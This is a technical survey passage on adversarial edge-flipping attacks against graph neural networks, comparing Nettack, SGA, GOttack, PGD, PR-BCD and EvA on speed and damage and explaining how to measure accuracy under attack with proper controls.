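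For example, suppose the target has three edges, so d_v = 4, and one of its neighbours also has three edges but shares no neighbours with it. That neighbour's weight is (1/4 + 1/4) / √(4 × 4) = 0.125. The attacker then connects the target to a distant node that has two edges. The target's count rises to 5, and the old neighbour's weight falls to (1/5 + 1/4) / √(5 × 4) = 0.101. The new neighbour, whose count rises to 4, also gets a weight of 0.101. The score therefore includes both the new neighbour's influence and the dilution of the old one's, which the gradient estimated inaccurately.

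The scores are exact only for the surrogate. For a full GCN, exact scoring would mean running the network once for every candidate.

Before each flip, Nettack lists the edges it may flip. An edge qualifies if it touches at least one node that the attacker controls and if the changed graph would pass the degree test. The test is quick to repeat for thousands of candidates because its result depends on the degrees only through the number of nodes above the minimum degree and the sum of the logarithms of their degrees. One flip changes the degrees of only two nodes, so Nettack can update both totals immediately. It has to rebuild the list after every flip because each flip shifts the degree distribution.

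For edge changes alone, the running cost grows in proportion to

Δ × |𝒜| × N × t

where Δ is the budget, |𝒜| is the number of nodes the attacker controls, N is the number of nodes in the graph and t is the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood. If a Cora paper has 40 papers within two hops, a direct attack with five flips updates about 540,000 weights, which is quick on any computer. An influencer attack through five other nodes costs five times as much.

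### What Nettack achieved under evasion in 2018

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack as an evasion attack on Cora, allowing it a number of changes equal to the target's degree plus two. Direct attacks succeeded against almost every target, and influencer attacks also worked.

This was an important early demonstration, but it gives later work little to compare with, because the paper plots the result as one dot per target and states no success rate for evasion. The test probably also included changes to the words of the papers in the graph. Nettack can change both words and edges, and the paper mentions restricting it to edges for only one method, DeepWalk, which ignores node features.

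In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues measured evasion rates for edge flips alone. On Cora, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of targets with one flip, 49.6% with two and 63.7% with five. These success rates are lower than the 2018 result but don't contradict it, because the benchmark's targets include more high-degree nodes, and five flips are fewer than the degree plus two for any node with at least four edges.

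### Searching only near the target

Nettack considers every node in the graph as a possible new neighbour, which is slow on large graphs. Li and colleagues designed SGA (Simplified Gradient-based Attack) to search only a small subgraph. It trains a linear surrogate, extracts the nodes within two hops of the target, and then repeatedly flips the edge with the largest gradient in this subgraph.

The restriction doesn't weaken deletions, because a two-layer model's prediction doesn't depend on edges outside the subgraph. It does limit additions, because most nodes near the target share its class on a homophilous graph. SGA therefore expands the subgraph with some extra candidate edges, but the attacker can still miss a better neighbour elsewhere. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the nodes' true labels, which a grey-box attacker would have to replace with pseudo-labels.

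SGA also deals with vanishing gradients. When the surrogate is very confident about the target, the cross-entropy is almost flat, and the gradients of all edges are close to zero. With two classes and a margin of 10, the slope is only 0.000045. SGA divides the scores by a scale factor before the softmax. A factor of 5 raises the slope about 500 times, to 0.024. With two classes, this doesn't change the order of the flips, but it keeps rounding errors from erasing the differences between them. Nettack doesn't have this problem because it uses the scores before the softmax.

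Li and colleagues report that SGA was up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack in direct attacks on PubMed. Ngo and colleagues' timings suggest that this figure covers only the final search. In their tests on PubMed with one flip, that search took 6.5 seconds per target for Nettack and 0.0033 seconds for SGA, a ratio of almost 2,000. But SGA also needed 0.33 seconds to extract each subgraph. With each attack's preparation included, SGA was about 24 times faster.

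### Searching by position in the graph

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search differently, limiting candidates to nodes, anywhere in the graph, that occupy a certain kind of position.

GOttack describes a node's position using graphlets, the possible patterns of two to five connected nodes. Within a graphlet, positions that are interchangeable by symmetry form an orbit. In a chain of three nodes, for example, the two ends share one orbit and the middle node has its own. There are 73 orbits in total. GOttack counts how often each node of the graph appears in each orbit and groups the nodes by their two most frequent orbits.

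GOttack uses the group of nodes whose most frequent orbits are 15 and 18. Orbit 15 is the end of a five-node chain, and orbit 18 is an end position in a branched pattern. Nodes in this group tend to lie on the periphery of the network. GOttack considers adding or removing edges only between the target and these nodes, and it scores each change using Nettack's loss and fast update. This reduces the candidates to about 23% of all nodes. The orbits don't depend on the target, so the attacker counts them only once, which takes 0.17 seconds on Cora.

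Alom and colleagues chose this group because existing attacks favoured it. The table compares the group's share of the nodes with its share of Nettack's first flips. BlogCatalog is a low-homophily network of bloggers.

| | Share of nodes | Share of Nettack's first flips |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% |
| CiteSeer | 22.0% | 51.6% |
| PolBlogs | 9.4% | 97.5% |
| PubMed | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% |

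The preference is strong on the first three datasets, weak on PubMed and absent on BlogCatalog, so it is not as universal as the paper's title suggests.

Alom and colleagues attribute the preference to distance, since peripheral nodes lead to remote parts of the graph, where labels are more likely to differ from the target's. Their measurements support this only weakly. The attack shortened the average path from the target to nodes with different labels by 0.03 steps, and to nodes with the same label by 0.02. A simpler explanation is that nodes at the ends of chains tend to have few edges, and a GCN gives such neighbours more weight. If this is the main reason, selecting candidates by their number of edges might work about as well as counting orbits.

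The paper's claim that GOttack takes about 55% of the time of the fastest competing attack also needs care. On BlogCatalog, GOttack took 512 seconds and Nettack 917, which matches that ratio, but FGA took 223 seconds and SGA 336.

### Speed and damage compared

Ngo and colleagues timed all four attacks on the same hardware. The table gives the time in seconds for one flip per target, without training the surrogate:

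| | Cora, 50 targets | PubMed, 50 targets | OGB arXiv, 1 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 0.36 | 13.7 | Out of memory |
| Nettack | 19.7 | 424 | 1,256 |
| SGA | 16.9 | 18.1 | 0.52 |
| GOttack | 8.1 | 154 | 615 |

On small graphs, FGA is by far the fastest because it gets all its scores from one gradient calculation. On OGB arXiv, a single flip takes about 21 minutes with Nettack and about ten with GOttack. It takes half a second with SGA, because the size of SGA's subgraph hardly depends on that of the full graph.

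The attacks differ much less in the damage they do. With one flip per target on Cora, they made a GCN misclassify between 26.3% (SGA) and 29.6% (Nettack) of targets under evasion, with standard deviations of about four to five points. FGA reached 27.9%, so its inaccurate scores weakened the attack little, if at all, on this dataset.

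## Choosing many edges together

A global attacker with a 5% budget on Cora can flip 271 of the 3.67 million node pairs, and the number of ways to choose them has over 1,200 digits. Greedy search picks one flip at a time and never undoes one. Other attacks choose the whole set together, either by adjusting all the flips at once or by comparing many complete sets.

### When flips work better together

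Two edge flips can have a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if either of two false edges would change a node's prediction, adding both still causes only one error. Greedy search largely avoids such redundant flips because it rescores the candidates after every flip. It has more trouble finding flips whose combined effect is larger than the sum.

This can happen in the averaging model if it has two rounds of mixing, like a two-layer GCN. Suppose three test papers each have a score of 0.1 and a single edge to the same hub paper, which has a score of 0.5. The hub is a training paper, so its prediction doesn't count. The first round gives each test paper (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3 and the hub (0.5 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.2. The second round gives each test paper (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25, so all three predictions are correct.

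The attacker can add two edges to isolated papers that score −1.5:

| False edges | Final averages of the test papers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| One at a test paper | −0.27, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| One at the hub | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0 |
| Two, at different test papers | −0.27, −0.27, 0.25 | 2 |
| Two at the hub | −0.03, −0.03, −0.03 | 3 |

One edge at the hub causes no errors, so a greedy search that counts errors adds an edge at one test paper, then at another, and ends with two errors instead of three. Giving credit for partial progress doesn't help here, because one edge at a test paper lowers the total of the three averages by 0.52 and one at the hub lowers it by 0.51, so the search still starts at a test paper.

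Trained networks show similar effects. *EvA* reports pairs of flips on Cora-ML that move the loss in one direction when made separately and in the opposite direction when made together. Scoring flips individually cannot reveal this interaction, even if the scores are accurate.

### Projected gradient descent

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adjust all possible flips at the same time. Their method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

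1. Give every pair of nodes a value s between 0 and 1. An absent edge gets the weight s, and a present edge gets the weight 1 − s.
2. Run the model on this weighted graph and calculate the gradient of the loss for every value.
3. Move all the values a step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the values back to the budget, then return to step 2.
5. After the last round, treat each value as a probability, draw actual flips at random several times, and keep the best draw that fits the budget.

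The projection finds the closest set of values that fits the budget. If a_i is a value after the gradient step, the projected value is

s_i = clip(a_i − μ)

where clip turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. The amount μ is zero if the clipped values already fit the budget. Otherwise, it is the amount that makes their total equal the budget.

Suppose a gradient step leaves three flips with values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the budget is 1. The total is 2.2, which is 1.2 over the budget. The projection subtracts 0.4 from each value, leaving 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

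If the third value had been 0.1, subtracting a third of the excess from each value would have made it negative. The projection instead sets it to zero and subtracts 0.35 from the other two, leaving 0.55 and 0.45. With millions of values, the attacker finds μ by repeatedly halving the range that must contain it. Twenty halvings determine μ to within about two millionths.

The final draw can still exceed the budget. With a budget of one flip and values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a draw contains no flips 27% of the time, one flip 48% of the time and more than one 25% of the time. The attacker discards draws that exceed the budget. If the values add up to a whole-number budget, each draw has at least a 50% chance of staying within it, so the 20 draws that Xu and colleagues make almost certainly include a valid one.

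PGD accounts for interactions between flips because it calculates each gradient with all the partial flips in place. It can also lower the value of a flip that looked useful early on, whereas a greedy search would keep that flip. However, PGD optimises a graph with fractional edges, which cannot exist. It might spread a budget of 271 over 2,710 flips with values of 0.1, and a draw of about 271 of them may do much less damage than the weighted graph did. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this gap.

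### What PGD achieved in 2019

Xu and colleagues tested PGD on Cora and CiteSeer with 5% of the edges flipped. The attacker had the trained GCN's weights but used another trained model's predictions in place of the true test labels. The table shows the share of 1,000 test nodes that the GCN misclassified, averaged over five splits:

| | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.2% | 28.9% |
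| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy search | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD with a Carlini-Wagner loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

On Cora, PGD raised the error rate by 9.8 points and greedy search by 7.0. This 2019 result suggested that adjusting the flips together helps, but the advantage depended on the loss. When Geisler and colleagues repeated the comparison on Cora-ML in 2021, they used the loss that suited each search, masked cross-entropy for greedy search and the tanh margin for PGD. At a 10% budget, greedy search reduced a GCN's accuracy to 64.1%, while PGD reduced it only to 66.2%.

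Xu and colleagues also designed a min-max attack for victims that will be retrained on the changed graph. Each round of the attack trains the model for 20 steps on the current weighted graph and then takes one PGD step against the new weights. On Cora, a retrained GCN misclassified 30.8% of test nodes after this attack and 29.6% after Meta-Self. On CiteSeer, the min-max attack's best result was 39.6%, and Meta-Self reached 39.7%. Xu and colleagues warn that poor weights from the retraining itself may account for part of the error.

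The min-max attack did less damage than PGD against the original GCN with fixed weights, with an error rate of at most 26.4% on Cora. Meta-Self reached only 22.7%, less than the greedy search. Both attacks are designed for a model that will be retrained on the edited graph, which makes them weaker in an evasion attack, where the model isn't retrained.

### A random block of pairs

PGD stores a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the memory it needs. Geisler and colleagues compare the size of the full adjacency matrix with the size of a list of existing edges. Products is a network of goods for sale, and Papers100M is a citation network:

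| | Nodes | Full matrix | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| OGB arXiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23.3 MB |
| OGB Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.47 GB |
| OGB Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32.3 GB |

An attack needs several times more memory than the matrix itself because the gradient calculation also stores intermediate results. Attacking PubMed takes around 20 GB, more than the 11 GB on the graphics cards that Geisler and colleagues used for most of their experiments. At the same ratio of memory to matrix size, attacking OGB arXiv would take about 1.5 TB.

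Their solution is projected randomized block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD. It follows the steps of PGD but considers only a random block of pairs at any time:

1. Draw a block of random pairs, larger than the budget, and give each a value of zero.
2. Calculate gradients for these pairs only, update their values and project them to the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with positive values and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half the values are positive, keep only the highest half.
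4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and refine the values of those that remain.
5. Return to the round with the highest loss, and draw the actual flips from its values.

The extra memory the attack needs depends on the size of the block instead of the number of possible pairs. The attack also needs memory to run the model, but a GCN can run on a list of existing edges.

On Cora-ML, a block of 500,000 pairs contains about one in eight of the possible pairs, so the attack can try nearly all of them many times in a few hundred rounds. OGB arXiv has 14.3 billion pairs, and even if the attack replaced a whole block of three million pairs in each of 500 rounds, it would try only about a tenth of them. This can still be enough, because a paper usually has thousands of possible false neighbours that would do similar damage, and the attacker needs only a few.

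On small graphs, PR-BCD worked about as well as ordinary PGD over a wide range of block sizes. At a 10% budget on Cora-ML, it reduced a GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for PGD. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although running the attack for more rounds partly made up for a small block. A greedy version, GR-BCD, permanently flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block. It reduced the GCN's accuracy to 62.2% in the same Cora-ML test.

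PR-BCD is also fast. On OGB arXiv, training a model for 500 rounds and attacking it for another 500 took less than two minutes in total. On Products, flipping roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, about the level of a network that ignores edges. Products has about 62 million edges, so the attacker made over 1.2 million flips.

### Adding a limit for each node

PR-BCD's projection controls only the total number of flips. Gosch and colleagues wanted to stop an attacker from rewiring whole neighbourhoods, so they replaced it with one that also limits the flips at each node. Finding the closest values that satisfy all these limits exactly is a hard problem, so their attack, LR-BCD, uses a greedy rule:

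1. Sort the flips in the block from the highest value to the lowest.
2. Accept a flip in full if the total budget and the limits of both its nodes allow it.
3. Otherwise, reduce it to fit what remains, which may be nothing.

Suppose the total budget is 2, each node can take one flip, and the candidates are u–v at 0.9, u–w at 0.8 and x–y at 0.5. When LR-BCD chooses the final whole flips, it accepts u–v, rejects u–w because u has reached its limit, and accepts x–y. Without node limits, an attacker would prefer u–v and u–w. Because LR-BCD goes through the candidates in sorted order in this last step, it doesn't need random draws to get whole flips.

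Sorting adds little computation. A block of 500,000 pairs takes around ten million comparisons, and memory still grows only with the size of the block. However, the greedy rule can miss a better combination. If choosing u–v rules out two flips with slightly lower scores, one at u and one at v, those two might have done more damage together.

### A genetic algorithm over complete sets

*EvA* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients and fractional edges. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and adds random changes. Dai and colleagues had tried a simpler genetic algorithm as a baseline in 2018.

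Each candidate in EvA is a complete set of flips. The algorithm numbers every pair of nodes and stores a candidate as a list of these numbers, one for each flip the budget allows. A list may contain the same pair twice, which counts as one flip, so a candidate can use less than the full budget. On Cora-ML, with a tenth of the papers under attack and a 5% budget, storing 1,024 candidates this way takes about 77,000 numbers, while storing a full matrix for each would take billions.

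The standard version runs for 500 rounds, each with four steps:

1. **Scoring.** Run the model on every candidate's version of the graph and measure its accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker.
2. **Selection.** Compare two random candidates and let the better one become a parent. Repeat this to find the other parents.
3. **Crossover.** Cut two parents' lists at the same places and join alternating pieces into a new list. With one cut in the middle, for example, [12, 85, 40, 7] and [33, 61, 9, 50] produce [12, 85, 9, 50]. EvA normally makes 30 cuts.
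4. **Mutation.** Replace each number with a new one with a probability of 1%.

Crossover can combine useful groups of flips from different parents, such as the two hub edges in the earlier example and a good group elsewhere in the graph. Unlike greedy search, it doesn't require every flip in a group to be useful by itself.

Most random mutations would be wasted, because flips far from the attacked nodes cannot affect their predictions. EvA therefore picks one end of each new pair from the attacked nodes, excluding those that the candidate already causes the model to misclassify. An excluded node can still be the other end, since connecting it to another attacked node may cause the model to misclassify that node too.

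An ablation study on Cora-ML, which compares versions with and without these features, shows that the scoring matters more than the mutation. The GCN's accuracy was 81.1% before the attack:

| Version | 5% budget | 15% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score, random mutation | 78.9% | 75.1% |
| Cross-entropy score, targeted mutation | 72.5% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy score, random mutation | 54.0% | 44.4% |
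| Accuracy score, targeted mutation | 53.0% | 37.7% |

Accuracy works as the score because many nodes are under attack. With 281 test papers, each new error lowers accuracy by 0.36 points, which is enough to rank the candidates. If there were only one target, every unsuccessful candidate would score the same, so EvA uses the tanh margin for targeted attacks. On Cora-ML, with up to ten edge flips per target, PR-BCD failed to change 16 predictions and EvA failed to change two.

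EvA and PR-BCD both use most of their budget on nodes with few edges, but EvA uses more of its budget than PR-BCD does on well-connected nodes and on nodes with high margins. This suggests that EvA finds combinations of edges that a search for the easiest nodes would miss.

### Splitting a large search into parts

On a large graph, even a big population covers only a tiny part of the possible sets of edge changes. *EvA* therefore divides the attacked nodes into groups and attacks one group at a time, giving each a share of the budget based on its number of edges. It keeps the changes for one group in place while it attacks the next.

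Splitting makes the search much smaller. With M possible pairs, a list of 75 flips can take M⁷⁵ forms, while three separate searches for 25 flips each cover only 3 × M²⁵ in total. But the attack can no longer coordinate flips across groups, and a later group's flips may undo some of the damage to an earlier one.

On Cora-ML, splitting had little benefit. On OGB arXiv, it made a large difference:

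| Budget | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvA in one search | 66.9% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| EvA in parts | 61.1% | 56.3% | 51.6% | 47.6% |

At a 1% budget, PR-BCD without splitting reduced accuracy to 66.3%, slightly lower than EvA did in one search. Much of EvA's advantage on this graph therefore comes from splitting. Splitting also made PR-BCD much stronger, although EvA was still stronger.

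### Checking the gain of 11 points

The abstract of *EvA* gives its advantage over the best previous attack as an average of about 11%, and the version of *EvA* published at the ICLR 2026 conference repeats this figure. The detailed results suggest that it means percentage points of accuracy. This is how a GCN did on Cora-ML in the inductive setting:

| Budget | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
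| PR-BCD | 76.4% | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 52.7% | 47.2% |
| EvA | 74.8% | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.7% | 35.4% |
| Difference in points | 1.6 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 11.8 |

The average difference is 10.5 points, but it is below five points at the two smallest budgets, which are the most realistic ones.

The gain also varies by graph and model. At a 10% budget, EvA's lead against a GCN was 12.6 points on PubMed and 16.0 on CiteSeer. Against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, EvA reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to 9.4% at a 15% budget, while PR-BCD reduced it to 39.9%. On Amazon Computers, a much denser network of products that people buy together, EvA's lead was 4.3 points at a 1% budget and 1.2 points at 5%. The 1.2-point lead is well within the variation between data splits.

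The advantage almost disappears in the transductive setting. At a 15% budget on Cora-ML, the three attacks compared left a GCN with between 58.7% and 60.8% accuracy. The inductive setting is the better test of robustness, but an 11-point gain is unlikely in transductive experiments.

It is also unclear whether both attacks were allowed the same number of flips. At the same percentage, EvA's budget rule allows almost twice as many flips on Cora-ML as the rule of Gosch and colleagues. Yet in EvA's experiments, accuracy under PR-BCD at a 10% budget is 58.5%, close to the 57.4% that Gosch and colleagues obtained with their smaller budget.

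This may be a coincidence, because the two teams trained their GCNs on different splits. But if PR-BCD also ran with the smaller budget in EvA's experiments, EvA at 5% should be compared with PR-BCD at 10%, which would reduce the gap from 13.5 points to 5.6. Counting the flips in the attacked graphs would show which budget PR-BCD used.

EvA also has a local version, which limits the number of flips at each node. It gives priority to flips that appear in many candidates and drops those that would break a limit. On Cora-ML at a 10% budget, this version reduced a GCN's accuracy to 56.1%, compared with 64.4% for LR-BCD, though LR-BCD had reduced accuracy to 59.2% in Gosch and colleagues' own test. On PubMed at a 15% budget, LR-BCD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 56.8% compared with 61.0% for EvA, which contradicts the claim in *EvA* that its local version consistently beats LR-BCD.

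EvA benefits more than PR-BCD from extra computing power. On PubMed, the two attacks performed similarly when each had less than a minute. EvA improved with a larger population and more rounds, while PR-BCD gained little from larger blocks or more rounds. With the standard settings, EvA runs the model on up to 512,000 versions of the graph. It can process many versions at once by combining them into one large graph with no edges between the parts, but this uses more memory, since a thousand copies of Cora-ML have about as many nodes as the Products graph.

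### Running a joint search on a surrogate

None of these attacks is grey-box in its original form. Each assumed some access to the victim that a grey-box attacker has to replace:

| Attack | Original assumptions | What the surrogate has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | The victim's weights, with predicted test labels | Gradients and the choice among random draws |
| PR-BCD | The victim's weights and the true labels | Gradients, pseudo-labels and the choice of the best round |
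| LR-BCD | The victim's weights and the full dataset | The same as for PR-BCD |
| EvA | The victim's predictions and the true labels of the attacked nodes | Pseudo-labels and the score of every candidate |

The attacker can keep LR-BCD's node limits unchanged, because they depend only on the graph. EvA doesn't need the victim's weights, so *EvA* presents it as a black-box attack. But half a million predictions is a lot to request from someone else's system, and the attacker would also need the true labels to calculate accuracies from the predictions. With a surrogate, the attacker can make the predictions without querying the victim and use pseudo-labels instead of true ones.

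It is easy to overlook the queries an attacker may use to choose between finished results. Xu and colleagues kept the random draw with the highest misclassification rate. If an experiment measures that rate on the victim, the attacker has made up to 20 queries, even if every gradient came from a surrogate. Choosing EvA's best candidate or PR-BCD's best round also uses queries if the comparison is made on the victim.

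Accuracy may also be a less suitable score when EvA attacks a surrogate. Once a candidate changes the surrogate's prediction for a node, pushing that node further past the boundary doesn't improve the score. Many nodes could end up only just misclassified, and a victim with slightly different weights might still classify them correctly. The tanh margin keeps improving for a short distance past the boundary, so it could work better in a grey-box attack, even though accuracy works better when EvA attacks the victim directly.

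A grey-box attacker could also replace accuracy with the expected gain under pseudo-labels, p₁ − p₂, summed over the nodes whose predictions change. EvA needs no gradient, so only the scoring step would have to change.

Blackknife, a 2026 attack by Gao and colleagues, uses a surrogate model. It pairs each deleted edge with an added edge of the same type, so the target node keeps the same number of edges of every type. But it attacks one target at a time, so it doesn't have to divide a shared budget among many nodes.

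## Measuring accuracy on the perturbed graph

Once the attacker has chosen the edge flips, the evaluator runs the victim model on the changed graph and counts its errors. A small mistake in this procedure can shift the result by several percentage points, and papers use the same name for different measures.

### The procedure

1. Train the victim on the clean graph, choose its settings using the validation nodes, and freeze its weights.
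2. Run it on the clean graph and save its prediction for every test node. The share that match the true labels is the clean accuracy. (In an inductive test, this graph includes the test nodes that were absent during training.)
3. Give the attacker the graph, the features and the training labels, and take back one changed graph.
4. Check that the flips fit the budget.
5. Run the frozen victim on the changed graph, recalculating Â from the new edges.
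6. Compare its predictions for the same test nodes with their true labels.

The evaluator needs the test labels in steps 2 and 6, but the attacker must not have them in step 3. It is safest to run the attack as a separate program that never loads those labels or the victim model.

Many networks also use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the hidden values during training. Dropout has to be off in steps 2 and 5, or the predictions will change from one run to the next even without an attack.

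### Four measures and an example

Let N be the number of test nodes. A node is "broken" if the victim model classified it correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards, and "repaired" if the reverse happened.

perturbed accuracy = (nodes classified correctly after the attack) / N

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy = (broken − repaired) / N

misclassification rate = 1 − perturbed accuracy

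attack success rate = broken / (nodes classified correctly before the attack)

Suppose there are 1,000 test nodes. The victim classifies 820 correctly before the attack and 720 afterwards:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 710 | 110 | 820 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 82% to 72%, a drop of 10 points. The misclassification rate after the attack is 28%, but the victim model already misclassified 18% of the nodes before the attack. The attack makes 110 of the 820 originally correct predictions wrong, so its success rate is 13.4%.

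The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show how many predictions changed. An attack that changed 200 predictions from correct to incorrect and 100 from incorrect to correct would also lower accuracy by 10 points, but its success rate would be 24.4%. A grey-box attack can be expected to correct some predictions because some pseudo-labels are wrong.

The formula for the success rate comes from *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a study of image classifiers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for the share of all inputs that the model misclassifies within the budget, which would be 28% here. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that some papers count any changed prediction as a success. By that rule, the 110 broken and 10 repaired nodes would give a rate of 12%, and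 any nodes that moved from one wrong class to another would raise it.

The choice of measure can also change how effective a defence looks. In their 2019 PGD experiments on Cora, Xu and colleagues reported that training a GCN on attacked graphs reduced the "attack success rate" from 28.0% to 22.0%, or by about a fifth. These figures are misclassification rates. Without an attack, the rate was already 18.2% for the ordinary model and 18.1% for the one trained on attacked graphs. The attack therefore added 9.8 percentage points of error to the ordinary model and 3.9 to the other, so the training reduced the error added by the attack by about 60%.

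### Why targeted results are not comparable

In a targeted test, researchers usually choose nodes that the victim model classifies correctly before the attack. Accuracy on those nodes starts at 100%, so there are no existing errors for the attack to correct, and the misclassification rate afterward equals the attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds on 30% of these targets, accuracy on them falls from 100% to 70%. That final accuracy is close to the 72% in the global example, where accuracy fell only 10 points, from 82%.

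The budgets also differ, because a targeted attack starts again from the clean graph for each target node, with a new set of edge flips. The choice of targets affects the result too.

If the targets are a random sample of the correctly classified nodes, a partial conversion is possible:

accuracy if each node were attacked separately = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

With a clean accuracy of 82% and a success rate of 30%, the formula gives an accuracy of 57.4% under attack. This figure summarizes a thousand separate attacks, so it still can't be compared with the accuracy after one global attack. The formula can also be used to calculate the success rate from the two accuracies. In the single-deletion experiment by Dai and colleagues, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 70.7%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 12.7%.

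### Controls

A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Six controls cover most of what can go wrong:

| Control | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Random flips with the same budget | How much damage any change of that size would do |
| A classifier that ignores edges | Whether the attacked victim still benefits from using edges |
| The surrogate's own accuracy | Whether a weak result is due to the search or to poor transfer |
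| A white-box attack | How much more damage a fully informed attacker could do |
| Several data splits and random seeds | How much of the result is chance |
| A curve over budgets | Whether the conclusion depends on one chosen budget |

### Random flips and classifiers without edges

Simple rules can do almost as well as an optimised attack. Ngo and colleagues allowed five edge flips per target on OGB arXiv. Their L¹D-RND rule made a GCN misclassify 36.7% of targets, while PR-BCD, run on a surrogate, reached 39.3%. The difference is smaller than the rule's standard deviation of 3.1 points, so this test gives little evidence that PR-BCD's gradients helped. SGA did clearly better than the rule, reaching 58.7%.

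If the attack flips edges at random, the evaluator should report the average accuracy over several draws, because picking the most damaging draw would require using the victim model's results.

The classifier that ignores edges serves as a reference line. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, measured two such classifiers, a neural network and logistic regression, on the same data as a GCN:

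| | GCN | Neural network without edges | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
| CiteSeer | 71.9% | 59.1% | 61.0% |
| PubMed | 77.8% | 70.0% | 64.1% |
| Amazon Computers | 82.6% | 44.9% | 64.1% |

On Cora, a GCN that loses 10 points of accuracy to an attack is still far more accurate than the control, which ignores edges. The same loss makes the GCN less accurate than the control on PubMed, where edges help less even without an attack. The control also has to be an accurate classifier. On Amazon Computers, using the neural network instead of logistic regression would lower the control's accuracy by 19 points.

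On Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues put the accuracy of a network without edges at around 60% and report that an undefended GCN falls below it at a budget of about 10%. The actual budget is probably a little higher, because their attacks at exactly 10% left the GCN with 62% to 66% accuracy in other tests. Defended models can also fall below a network without edges. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), even the three most robust of the existing models tested did so as the budget for each target grew.

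The same control identifies models that are robust only because they ignore edges. GNNGuard defends a model by removing edges between dissimilar nodes. On Chameleon, a heterophilous network of Wikipedia pages, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard removed every edge, and every attack scored 0%. They chose targets only from nodes that the model classified correctly, so that score doesn't show how many nodes the model misclassified without edges. Judging whether the defence was worth having would require comparing the model's clean accuracy with that of a classifier built to ignore edges.

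### The surrogate and the white-box reference

Suppose a grey-box attack lowers the victim's accuracy from 82% to 79%. If the attack lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 82% to 60%, the search worked but the edge flips transferred poorly. If the surrogate's accuracy fell only to 78%, the search was weak, and a surrogate closer to the victim would not help much. The evaluator should calculate these accuracies with true labels, because the surrogate always matches its own pseudo-labels on the clean graph.

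The white-box reference attack uses the victim's weights and may use the true test labels. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack might do more damage. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no allowed change can alter a prediction. The white-box result is therefore an estimate of the worst case, and the victim may be less robust than this estimate suggests.

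A white-box attacker can make any flip a grey-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should do at least as much damage. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this. If flips found on a surrogate do more damage than flips found on the victim, the white-box search has probably failed. One possible cause is gradient masking, where the victim's gradients give the search no useful direction even though damaging changes exist.

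Faulty software is another cause. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks on image classifiers by how closely they matched the best known attack over a range of budgets. The APGD attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They found that such gaps often come from details like the choice of loss or the number of restarts.

For targeted attacks, Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining the attacks' results on each example instead of comparing averages, so that a target counts as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it. If two attacks each succeed on 15 of 50 targets and share eight of them, 22 targets are vulnerable, which is 44% rather than the 30% measured for each attack alone. This doesn't work for global attacks, because each attack uses the whole budget to produce a different graph, and no single graph contains all the errors.

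### Data splits and seeds

A split assigns nodes to training, validation and testing. Shchur and colleagues tested models on 100 random splits of each dataset, with 20 sets of random starting weights per split. They also compared the standard split with one other random split of the same size. On PubMed, a GCN's accuracy was 79.0% on the standard split and 69.5% on the other. Changing the split alone lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, about as much as the attack did in the worked example.

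The ranking of models changed with the data split. A graph attention network was the best of four models on Cora and CiteSeer with the standard split, but the GCN was best on both datasets with the other split. Attacks that differ by a point or two on one split may therefore rank in the opposite order on another.

Starting weights usually matter less, but not always. On Amazon Photo, another product graph, the graph attention network scored below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs, although its median was close to that of the other models. An evaluator who attacked one of those failed models would learn little about the attack, and a few such models can distort an average.

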